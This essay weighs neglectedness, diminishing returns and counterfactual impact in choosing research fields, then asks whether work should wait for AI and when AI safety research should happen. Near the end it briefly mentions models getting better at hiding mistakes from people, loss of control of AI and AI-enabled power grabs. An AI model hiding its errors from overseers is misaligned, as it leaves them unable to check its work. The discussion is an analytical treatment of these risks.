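The best-known evidence that later researchers add less comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Their measure is

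research productivity = growth rate of output ÷ effective number of researchers

Output can be chip density, crop yield or the productivity of the whole economy. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which is roughly how many people the money could hire. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep chip density growing by 35% a year indefinitely.

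| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower |
| Chip density | 1971 to 2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969 to 2009 | 23 times higher | 52 times lower |
| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1969 to 2009 | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2007 | 9 times higher | 11 times lower |
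| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968 to 2011 | 24 times higher | 25 times lower |

Research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Cotton is an exception to this trend, and productivity in drug research recovered somewhat after 2007.

The measure can mislead anyone who wants to do good rather than explain economic growth, because it counts a doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress whether a chip starts with a thousand transistors or a billion. Chips now hold about a million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, so each researcher adds over 50,000 times as many as before, even though a doubling takes 18 times as many people. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a What's New Under the Sun newsletter article on this research, gives two reasons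 to focus on the growth rate anyway. Research money buys better computers and draws on deeper knowledge as the economy grows, so a steady effort should sustain a steady rate, and most people have come to expect and care about that rate. These are good reasons for an economist forecasting growth, but a medical researcher wants to know how many lives her work will save rather than the percentage increase in lives saved.

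The medical cases are more useful to a researcher choosing a field because Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure had fallen to just over one. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by publications, so part of this fall could reflect researchers publishing more papers for the same amount of work. They also found that the productivity of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and they suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

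Critics also object that the case studies measure the wrong output. Some crop research aims at resistance to pests or drought, which may not raise yields in an ordinary year. What's New Under the Sun accepts the point but calculates that it could explain the figures only if the share of corn research aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95%, which seems too large a drop.

In May 2026, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues posed a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed American firms from 1977 to 2021 and counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. Patents per research dollar rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth didn't weaken. The researchers conclude that something other than the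 difficulty of finding ideas has held growth back, possibly a decline in what firms gain from one another's ideas. Patents cover only some ideas, and these are correlations, but the study separates the production of ideas from their effect on growth, which Bloom and colleagues couldn't do.

It challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find more than it challenges the case for neglected fields. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its research spending would get only about 40% more patents, which is close to the square-root law that seemed to fit the early phases of mathematics and physics. A firm isn't a field, but the figures suggest that extra effort brings diminishing returns at any given time, whether or not those returns have worsened since the 1970s.

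A fall in research productivity also doesn't mean that people should avoid a field. In chip research, productivity fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35%, so each 1% of progress came with a 0.2% fall in productivity. Across the whole economy, each 1% of progress came with a fall of more than 3%. Productivity in chip research fell quickly mainly because so many people joined the field, and Bloom and colleagues think they joined because demand for better chips made the work worthwhile anyway.

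### Fields that are too small to work well

A field with three researchers may have no journal, no shared instruments and nobody to train students or check results. The fourth researcher could then be more useful than the third. Donny Feng, a forum writer, argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. He attributes the early rise to upfront costs, learning from experience and benefits that grow with adoption.

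Feng's main example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, most of it solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He thinks more money would speed up the spread of batteries, charging stations and new grid connections, so a rule that favours neglected technologies would send investors away too early. His argument is stronger for the grid than for panels, because panels follow an experience curve and each extra one lowers their cost by less now than when there were few. The example is also about building things that already work, so we may not learn much about research from it.

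Broi uses a small game to illustrate the problem. Alice and Bob can each choose an easy project or an ambitious one that needs them both. If both choose the ambitious project, they do 2 units of good. If both choose the easy one, they do 1 unit. If they split up, the one on the easy project does 0.6 units and the other does none. If Alice and Bob always take the easiest work first, they will both choose the easy project and do half the good they could have done.

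In a competitive industry, a firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and keep expanding until growth no longer lowers its costs. Research fields have no equally reliable way to grow. A funder may never learn that a field with five people would work much better with twenty, so the field can stay too small.

Broi himself gives the best reply to his objection when he points out that people usually don't know where the threshold is. A campaign for a new law either succeeds or fails, but donors can only guess how much more money it needs. If the chance that the next dollar will be decisive falls as spending rises, expected returns diminish, as they do in Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty.

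This reply is weaker when people know roughly how many researchers a field needs. Suppose a field has five researchers and needs about twenty to support a journal and train students. A sixth person who joins alone may accomplish little, while a funder who pays for fifteen posts gets the full benefit. Unlike the small gold deposit, which was best for a single digger, this kind of small field is best for a team. An individual should still consider it if her arrival would attract others, or if she knows that a funder plans to expand it.

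### Work that pays only when it is finished

Some projects do little good until the last part is in place. Eliminating an infectious disease is an example, because a disease that survives in one district can spread again. If such a project needs a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour counts equally towards finishing it. Diminishing returns then seem irrelevant, and so does the case for neglected fields, which depends on them.

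But neglect can still matter because of timing. Suppose two projects each need 1,000 more researcher-years, with a hundred people working on one and ten on the other until they finish. An extra year of work brings the larger group's finish forward by a hundredth of a year, or about four days, and the smaller group's by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If both results would do the same amount of good per year once they arrived, the extra year does ten times as much good in the smaller group, even though a researcher gets as much done in either group.

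The advantage depends on the smaller group finishing, which would take a century at its present size. If the group is likely to give up, most of the extra year's expected value disappears, unless the newcomer also makes success more likely.

### Fields that are empty for a good reason

A field may also be small because people looked at it carefully and decided it was hopeless. In that case, a researcher who treats its small size as an opportunity is ignoring what those people learned.

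A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the good that a field does is

(v + u) × ln r

where r is the resources that people put into it, v is its combined importance and tractability as an outsider estimates them, and u is the part she can't see. The next unit of resources does (v + u) ÷ r of good.

Suppose two fields look equally promising to her, with v at 100 for both, but one has 1,000 researchers and the other has 100. If those researchers chose their fields at random, she can't infer anything about u from the sizes of the fields. On average u is zero, so she should expect to do 0.1 units of good in the large field and 1 unit in the small one, which is the usual argument for neglected fields.

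If the other researchers share her values, know u, and always go where one more person would do the most good, they will keep moving until the next person would do as much good in one field as in the other. Since the large field has ten times as many people, v + u must then be ten times as high there. It might be 200 in the large field and 20 in the small one, so that she would do 0.2 units of good in either. The small field seemed better only because her estimate was wrong. Even the first researcher in an empty field would do less good there than in either of these two.

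Real researchers are somewhere between these cases. They know things that an outsider doesn't, but they also follow grants, fashion and their supervisors' interests. So neglect is usually some reason to enter a field, but a weaker one than the formula implies. It is weakest when the people who stayed away were well informed and had the same goals as the researcher deciding whether to enter.

In the model, if the field is small for reasons unrelated to u, such as patients being too poor to buy a drug, its size is no evidence that u is low, and the tenfold advantage returns. People who want to use neglectedness should therefore look for fields that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do.

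### Asking why nobody works on it

Neglect is often an encouraging sign when it comes from a lack of profit. A company that turns down a treatment for poor patients because it wouldn't make money hasn't shown that the treatment wouldn't work. The same applies to work that mainly benefits future generations or animals, since neither can pay or vote. Neglect due to low prestige is encouraging too, because someone who spends five years checking other people's results may do a lot of good and still lose a job to a person with a new theory.

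Neglect caused by a lack of data is a less clear reason to enter a field. Good scientists can stay out of a subject only because they couldn't publish anything on it, and whoever collects the first data set may make the subject much easier for everyone who follows. But if no existing instrument can make the necessary measurements, the field is neglected because it is intractable, at least for now.

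Neglect is a reason to avoid a field when informed researchers have rejected it. If several capable groups tried an approach, stopped, and can explain what went wrong, a newcomer needs a reason to expect a different result, perhaps a new instrument. She should also be suspicious of an empty field where success would bring ordinary rewards. A cheap method of storing electricity for months would make its inventor rich, so if hardly anyone is pursuing a particular method, others may well know of a problem with it.

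The reason for the neglect also affects what kind of work would help. If people have merely overlooked a problem, a good review article or a small grant programme may bring in others, and a researcher may do more good by writing that review than by working in the laboratory. If the problem is that patients can't pay, publicity alone won't create a market, and the field may need donors for as long as the research lasts.

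Some critics of neglectedness argue that a researcher who makes the effort to examine a field no longer needs to count the people working in it, because she learns more from even a brief look at its open problems. They add that nobody starting a business would stay out of an industry because others had invested heavily in it, without looking further. On this view, it is a mistake to dismiss work on climate change merely because governments already spend billions on it.

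They are right that if a researcher has found a specific, promising project that nobody is doing, it hardly matters that thousands of people work elsewhere in the field. The headcount is most useful earlier, when she has fifty fields to consider and can't study them all. After a closer look, it still helps her judge how likely it is that someone has already tried her idea. A field's size can also mislead her about what is scarce. Feng points out that a field may have plenty of money and too few people with the right skills, so a skilled researcher may have good reason to enter a field whose large budget is a reason for donors to stay away.

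### Neglected genes and diseases

Biology is a crowded science with large neglected areas. According to *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014), a study of genes active in the brain, more than a third of all protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function after two decades of intensive work. Most of the attention goes to a small set of genes. A biologist deciding whether to study the others needs to know whether scientists ignore them because they matter less or for some other reason.

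Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict how much attention each human gene receives, using a small set of its chemical, physical and biological properties and what scientists already knew about the matching genes in laboratory organisms. These predicted the number of papers on a gene, the year of the first report on it, and its funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. For genes linked to disease, they also predicted whether anyone had developed drugs against them.

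Biologists may have first studied the genes that were easiest to study, and later scientists and drug companies may have followed them. Prediction alone can't establish this, because a property that makes a gene easy to study might also make it important. But the results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a careful ranking by medical value, and new methods can change which genes are easy to study.

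A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024), looked for the point at which scientists drop these genes. Many experiments measure thousands of genes at once and pick out "hits", the genes that appear to be involved in what the scientists are studying. Earlier work had shown that understudied genes are frequently hits, so scientists can't justify ignoring them for lack of hits. The study found that scientists shift towards familiar genes when they summarise and write up their results, and that this shift persists in the studies that follow.

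This is fairly good evidence that scientists didn't reject these genes on the merits, since they can't have found a gene hopeless if they never followed it up. They may still have sensible reasons for leaving it out, because a gene with no literature is hard to interpret and may need new laboratory tools before anyone can study it properly. A biologist who can make those tools can find leads in published experiments that other people funded but didn't pursue.

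Researchers can similarly compare the harm each disease does with the research it receives. Suppose one disease accounts for 10% of the healthy years of life lost and 2% of medical papers, while another accounts for 1% of the years lost and also 2% of papers. The first receives a tenth as much research relative to the harm it does. If the two were equally tractable, the next researcher would do about ten times as much good by working on the first.

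People can go on dying of a disease long after scientists have learned how to prevent it. Measles still kills children in places that vaccination doesn't reach, although the vaccine is cheap and works well. Even if few papers on measles appear each year, another laboratory scientist may be able to do little about these deaths, while someone who studies how to get vaccines to remote villages might do a great deal.

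## What is a discovery worth if others, or AI systems, would make it later?

A researcher who finds a neglected gene or disease to work on still needs to know what would happen if she left it alone. The *counterfactual impact* of her work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Often somebody else would take up the same problem a few years later, in which case her impact is mostly that the discovery comes sooner.

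People in effective altruism call the general problem replaceability. *Superintelligence 29*, a post for an online reading group, gives the example of someone who solves a mathematical question. The answer comes somewhat sooner, and the person who would have found it later does something else, which a third person might otherwise have done, and so on, in a chain that nobody can fully trace. Cotton-Barratt's estimates include both how much sooner the solution arrives and the value of the resources that others no longer need to spend on it.

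### A discovery as a change of date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom began the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of advanced AI, with a colleague's remark that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't." Bostrom called this harsh but thought it hinted at a truth. Olle Häggström (2014) quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* and defends it, although he expected it to anger his fellow mathematicians.

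Bostrom proposed thinking of a discovery as an act that moves the arrival of information to an earlier date. The value of the discovery is then the value of having the information in the meantime. Suppose a vaccine would save 40,000 lives a year, and another laboratory would have found it nine months later. The team that found it first has saved about 30,000 lives, however long people go on using the vaccine.

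For a theorem, the same nine months may be worth almost nothing. Bostrom thought a slightly earlier answer was most likely to matter when people use it at once, either for a practical purpose or as a basis for more theory that is itself important and urgent. He wanted to compare the time gained with what a world-class mathematician could have achieved on another problem.

In a footnote he said he didn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy, and that it was probably very good that some people follow their curiosity without thinking about its usefulness. He suggested only that some of the best minds might move to theoretical problems where a slightly earlier solution makes a difference. So the argument is about where the next mathematician should go, and it would weaken as more of them moved.

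### How long a lead lasts

To apply Bostrom's account, we need to estimate how much sooner the answers come. Cotton-Barratt offers an estimate from medicine, where adding 1% to the accumulated research effort raises healthy life expectancy by about 0.2 months. The whole gain would be permanent if nobody would ever have done the work otherwise, but Cotton-Barratt points out that people will probably do the research later if they don't do it now.

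If a donor pays for extra work equal to 1% of everything a field has done so far, and the field grows by 3% a year, the donation puts the field about four months ahead of schedule. The extra work stays the same size while the field keeps growing, so its share of the total shrinks. If returns are logarithmic, the lead shrinks at the same rate.

| Years since the extra work | Extra work as a share of the total | Lead in healthy life expectancy | Time ahead of schedule |
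|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2 months | 4 months |
| 23 | 0.5% | 0.1 months | 2 months |
| 47 | 0.25% | 0.05 months | 1 month |

The total value of this shrinking lead over all future years is about 33 times its value in the first year. An estimate that ignored others catching up would count 100 times the first year's value over a century, about three times too much.

Cotton-Barratt used the method to estimate what medical research costs for each year of healthy life it adds. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) describes the calculation, which he considered very preliminary. He guessed that the world puts the equivalent of $600 billion a year into medical research, that each decade of it adds half a year of healthy life per person, and that 3 billion people benefit. He counted the gain only for the people who die in a given year, about 1 in 70. On these assumptions,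 one year of research adds about 2 million healthy years at first and about 70 million in the long run. The long-run total implies a cost of roughly $8,500 per healthy year, with a 90% range of $2,000 to $36,000.

By this estimate, rich countries spend too little on medical research, since Britain's National Health Service typically paid up to around $50,000 for an extra year of healthy life. But the average dollar spent on research still did less good than a dollar spent on mosquito nets. Some areas of research may do much better than average. Ballpark estimates by Max Dalton, summarised by Cotton-Barratt, suggest that carefully targeted research on neglected diseases could do more good per dollar than the best direct health programmes.

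Cotton-Barratt assumes that extra work doesn't change what other funders do later. But a promising result might attract money, or funders might leave because the best opportunities have gone. He also counts the resources that an early solution frees for other uses, but he thinks this rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström accepts Bostrom's view of discovery but describes a case where it gives a strange answer. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a famous problem, on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different proof. He assumes that the teams worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that a proof would have taken another ten years if neither team had found one. Häggström admits that the second assumption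 is plainly false and that the third is speculation.

Under these assumptions, Linusson and Wästlund's work was worthless because the other team's proof would have arrived that day anyway, and by the same reasoning the other team's work was worthless too. Yet together the two teams brought the result forward by ten years. Häggström notes that the proofs differ from a hot dog and a bun, which can be worth little separately and a lot together, because each proof contains everything people wanted.

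One reply divides the ten years between the teams using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group achieves. Put the members in some order, work out what each adds to those before it, and take the average over every possible order. Two teams, A and B, have only two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 years | 0 years |
| B, then A | 0 years | 10 years |
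| Average | 5 years | 5 years |

The shares now add up to the ten years the teams gained together. If B would have needed another year to finish, B alone would have brought the result forward by nine years. A would then add ten years when it is counted first and one when it is counted second, for an average of 5.5, and B would average 4.5.

The Shapley value is a sensible way to share a prize but a bad way to choose a problem. Suppose each team could do other work worth as much as bringing this proof forward by three years. A's Shapley value is five years, so A would stay if it chose the option with the larger number. But if B is certain to finish, A could leave without delaying the proof, and the world would gain the other work as well. If both teams leave for this reason, the proof comes ten years later and their other work is worth only six years, so they need to know each other's plans.

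In practice, each team has to guess whether the other will succeed. Suppose A is sure of its own proof and thinks B has a 60% chance of finding one at the same time. The expected value of A's proof is then 40% of ten years, or four years, so A should stay. If B's chance is 80%, the value is two years and A should leave. Both teams look worthless in Häggström's example only because he judges them once both are known to have succeeded.

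### How often does someone else get there?

To apply this to a real problem, a researcher needs to know how likely other people are to solve it, and how soon. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) writes that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which scientists independently made the same discovery, sometimes nearly simultaneously and sometimes years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 cases by 1922. Merton called such discoveries "multiples" and pointed out that people had also repeatedly rediscovered the idea that multiples occur.

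Two years earlier, Merton had proposed, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need a special explanation. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

If Merton was right, most discoveries are valuable only because we get them sooner than we would have from someone else. But a list of discoveries that several scientists made independently doesn't show how much sooner that usually is. It also leaves out those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists must work on a problem before one of them is likely to solve it. Merton warned that a funder who cut the number of scientists on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication" might lose the discovery, at least for a time.

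Suppose five teams work independently on a problem, and each has a 30% chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, compared with 30% for a single team. The extra teams therefore help, although two or more teams will succeed almost half the time, and a funder looking back might then think the extra ones were a waste. A sixth team would add another 5 percentage points. If its members care only about getting a solution within five years, that is a fair measure of its expected contribution.

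Merton also argued that a second discovery can be useful in itself. Scientists sometimes overlook a published finding until somebody makes it again, and are more likely to notice two announcements than one. Independent results also help confirm each other. But he accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which any competent scientist could solve by working on them seriously.

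He argued that other people would eventually have made even a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. So a genius may bring each result forward by only a few years and still free many others to do different work.

Newer evidence about the losers of these races comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to work out the shapes of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, makes it possible to identify teams that worked on the same protein. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scooped teams received 21% fewer citations. Their projects were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal (Kellogg Insight, 2025). But an earlier version of the study found that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all (Hill and Stein, 2023).

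A team that comes second still gets about four-fifths of the citations it would have had if it had come first, even if its paper adds little to the winner's. The winner gets the full number even if the other team was only weeks behind. So neither team can use its citations to judge how much its work sped up the discovery.

Duplication may be most common on the most important problems. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom* (2020), scientists decide whether to start a project and how long to develop it before publishing. The projects with the highest potential attract the most competitors, who rush to publish first. The model therefore predicts that the most important projects produce the lowest-quality work. If so, a researcher drawn to a famous problem should expect others to solve it without her, but she may still be able to improve on their rushed answer.

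### Questions that could wait for better researchers

Bostrom extended his argument from human rivals to future minds. He argued that superintelligent machines, or even people with moderately enhanced intelligence, would answer fundamental questions better than today's thinkers can. He suggested postponing some of the "eternal questions" and working instead to increase the chance that humanity will have competent successors. Questions about how to make advanced AI safe can't be postponed in this way, because people have to settle them before those successors exist.

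The project in the previous section had a hundred researchers and 1,000 researcher-years of work left, so one extra researcher-year brought the finish forward by about four days. If AI systems start doing the work of 10,000 researchers after five years, they will finish the remaining half in under three weeks. An extra researcher-year of human work today would then bring the finish forward by less than an hour.

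Now suppose people need the answer before those systems arrive. The value of the extra year then lies in the chance that it produces a solution that would otherwise come too late. For the earlier problem that had taken 1,000 researcher-years and might take up to a million, that chance is about 1 in 10,000 if a hundred researchers keep working until the deadline. If a solution would prevent a catastrophe, even that chance could easily be worth more than having most scientific results an hour earlier.

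For problems without a deadline, Cotton-Barratt gives a rule for when a sole funder should wait. Money spent now might bring a solution a year earlier, while money saved for a year earns interest and buys more research later. If interest is 3% and there is an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a thousandfold, the funder should keep spending until the total reaches about twice the annual benefit of a solution.

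He notes that the interest rate should also reflect changes in the cost of research. If better AI meant that money saved for a year would buy 30% more research, the funder should stop once the total reached about a fifth of the annual benefit. Waiting would then be the better choice for many problems, though not for a barely studied problem with a huge annual benefit.

People have also argued for deferring AI safety research. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought dangerous AI might be hundreds of years away, and he couldn't see how to work on it productively. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* replied that people would notice if Mars were overcrowded, but they might not notice when safety research became possible, or it might become possible only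 after it was too late. The commenter suggested that researchers who prefer to wait decide in advance which test result or forecast would make them start.

### How soon will AI do the research?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely, and the philosopher Toby Ord collected several in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median forecast for AI that can do all remote work.

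Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. But he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and the upper end of his 80% range is after 2050. Ord forecasts what he calls transformative AI, which could take over the world if its goals were wrong and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he still thought it was likely a decade away.

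Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive weakens the case for deferral. Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. He once thought there wasn't time to write another book and have it matter, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, so his has roughly a four-in-five chance of being in time.

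The same reasoning applies to the project with a hundred researchers. Suppose there is an even chance that AI takes over the work after five years, and otherwise people finish it. An extra year of human work then brings the answer forward by almost two days on average, half as much as without AI. The extra year becomes nearly worthless only if the researcher is almost certain that AI will soon solve her problem.

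She might reasonably be almost certain about some problems. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) uses Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have clear goals, known methods and unambiguous tests of success, and ill-structured problems, which someone must first formulate. Language models are increasingly good at well-structured work, such as derivations and programming, but experienced researchers report that the models often fall short at finding problems worth solving.

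Ord made a similar distinction in the 2026 interview, according to a summary by Wiblin. He thinks current models may be able to make progress by "hill climbing", or improving in small steps. In his view, they hadn't yet shown that they could produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. These judgements are about current models, so they are weak evidence of what AI will be able to do by the end of a ten-year project.

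Ord also worries that models are getting better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers may become vaguer and harder to falsify instead of more accurate. This concern applies less to a proof that a computer can check line by line than to an argument in philosophy. Deferral therefore looks most reasonable for well-defined questions whose answers people can verify easily.

Other work will remain scarce even if reasoning becomes abundant. Ting and colleagues say that progress in astronomy depends mainly on new observations, such as those from the James Webb Space Telescope. AI could analyse old data many times faster without supplying those observations. A biologist who collects samples or builds a new instrument may likewise be harder to replace than one who analyses published data.

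AI also changes how a researcher should judge neglectedness. A tool that makes everyone in a field ten times as productive, including her, doesn't change her share of the field's work, but if AI systems do research without her, her share falls as though thousands of people had joined. AI also makes projects tractable that once took too much labour, and Ting and colleagues fear that scientists will drift towards the problems AI makes easy instead of the important ones.

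### Understanding, and knowing what to ask

Another objection to deferral is that the work matters more than the result. Häggström considered the idea that a mathematical discovery is valuable mainly because of the thinking that ordinary humans put into it. He sees some appeal in this for music and literature, and he enjoys games between chess grandmasters far more than stronger games between computers. But hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can appreciate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Häggström thought that making this argument came close to asking taxpayers to fund mathematics because mathematicians enjoy it.

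A commenter on Häggström's post replied that mathematicians are trying to understand mathematical structures, and that proven theorems are just a by-product. Häggström agreed that progress means more than proofs and includes organising knowledge and passing it on to other sciences, but he asked whether ordinary humans had to do that work.

Ting and colleagues make a better case for human understanding. They favour the view that understanding a system means being able to characterise it, explain it so that other people can reconstruct it in their minds and, where possible, control it. A correct prediction that nobody can explain therefore meets only part of the goal of science. An AI system might find the explanation and teach it to people, so this argument alone doesn't rule out deferring the work.

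They also argue for keeping people working, because astronomers who hand routine problems to AI may lose the expertise they need to find new ones. Bostrom's proposal has the same weakness if too many people follow it. A field that paused for fifteen years would also lose teachers and students, and there might be nobody left who could judge an AI's answers. This isn't a strong objection to moving a few mathematicians, which is all Bostrom's footnote suggested.

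Another commenter on Häggström's post argued that science often advances when somebody asks a new question. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then less than a century old. The commenter thought a fifty-year delay in finding the theorem would have made no difference, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. One of Fermat's theorems was more than three centuries old when it was put to use in cryptography. The commenter thought the most valuable step in both cases was posing an interesting question, so an AI system that could only prove existing conjectures wouldn't be enough.

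The search-engine example partly supports Bostrom, since discovering the theorem fifty years later would have done no harm. But nobody in the early twentieth century could have known when people would need it, and the commenter doubted that anyone can usually predict such dates. New antibiotics are a possible exception. Häggström replied that researchers have to set priorities despite this uncertainty, so they should use their best guesses.

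Some philosophy may also be urgent, as Bostrom said, because parts of it bear on the risks in his book. One member of the reading group argued that the hardest problems the book raises are about what people mean by "value". If people need to decide what an advanced AI should aim for before they build it, they can't leave that question to the AI.

### When should safety research happen?

Toby Ord considered this question in an essay, written the same year as Bostrom's book, about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. His main reason for delaying work was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see how to prevent it. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that another risk was greater, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same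 work anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other work is better done early. Changing direction saves more effort the earlier people do it, and people can use skills for longer if they learn them sooner. An hour spent persuading others to join could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research must be done in stages, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was less sure how much this mattered, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He recommended spending more of the next decade on setting a course, building skills and attracting people, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later.

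That decade is over. At the time, experts' median forecasts for roughly human-level AI were 2040 to 2050, or about 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is now about 12 years away. By his reasoning, nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to postpone specific research on AI safety.

Ord later added an argument from Cotton-Barratt for starting AI safety research early even if dangerous AI is probably distant. If it comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, so each person's work will have contributed more. Suppose safety research will total 5,000 researcher-years if dangerous AI comes early and 100,000 if it comes late. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of work is worth 20 times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 10% chance, it accounts for over two-thirds of the expected value of an extra year of work today.

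In the comments on *Broad Timelines*, one reader argued that most people should focus on the possibility that AI arrives soon. The reader thought that researchers could aim this work more precisely, because less will have changed by then, and that it would usually remain useful if AI came later. Ord agrees that preparing for early arrival has special advantages, but he wants a balanced mix of work for early and late arrival. Training students or starting a new field can do far more good if there is time for the effort to compound. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

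AI systems may also automate much of safety research. If systems that are useful but not yet dangerous can do most of it, today's researchers could be like the hundred people whose extra year saved less than an hour. But there may be little time between the first AI that can do this research and the first AI that makes it necessary. People would have to decide whether to trust the results. A mistaken proof in pure mathematics usually does little harm while mathematicians look for the error, but a company could release an AI system because of a mistaken argument that it is safe. A researcher who expects AI to do most safety research therefore has a strong reason to work now on ways to check its results.

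## How do biology, physics and AI safety compare?

A single score for "biology" would be of little use to biologists, because their work differs so much in its effect on large risks. One may design air filters to stop an engineered virus while another studies how beetles digest wood. The same is true of physics, where some researchers look for dark matter and others work out how to verify that a country has dismantled its warheads.

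A useful comparison splits biology into pandemic prevention, which aims to stop the worst natural or deliberate outbreaks, and general biomedical research. It splits physics into fundamental physics, the search for the basic laws of nature, and work on the risks from nuclear weapons and energy use. The main energy risk is climate change.

AI safety also covers several problems. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours merged its separate categories into one ranking and dropped "meta" problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because they were hard to compare with the rest. By March 2026, the top three problems were, in order, people losing control of AI systems, the use of AI to seize power, and pandemics. War between great powers, factory farming, infectious disease in poor countries and climate change ranked lower. The main list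 didn't include general biomedical research or fundamental physics.

Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on advanced AI and stopped investigating unrelated problems. Its ranking of climate change and global health therefore relies on older research, which it says is unlikely to stay up to date.

A researcher should also consider a field's problems separately from the skills it teaches. Pandemic prevention is a biological problem, but according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, it most needs engineers and people who can build organisations. They could make cheaper protective equipment, fit buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air, and regularly sequence waste water to catch new viruses early. A physicist could do the ultraviolet work without learning much virology. Similarly, Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he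 helped found Anthropic. Someone with a physics degree who decides that fundamental physics does little to reduce risk can therefore still use most of her training on other problems.

### How large are the risks?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several causes over the next hundred years. He gave 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. These are his judgements, and they already allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

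In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on the risks and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions) answered similar questions. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly persuaded each other.

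Superforecasters have a better record on ordinary questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome they had given about a 2% chance. That is a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress, though they could be wrong about how soon a technology will arrive and still be right about how dangerous it is.

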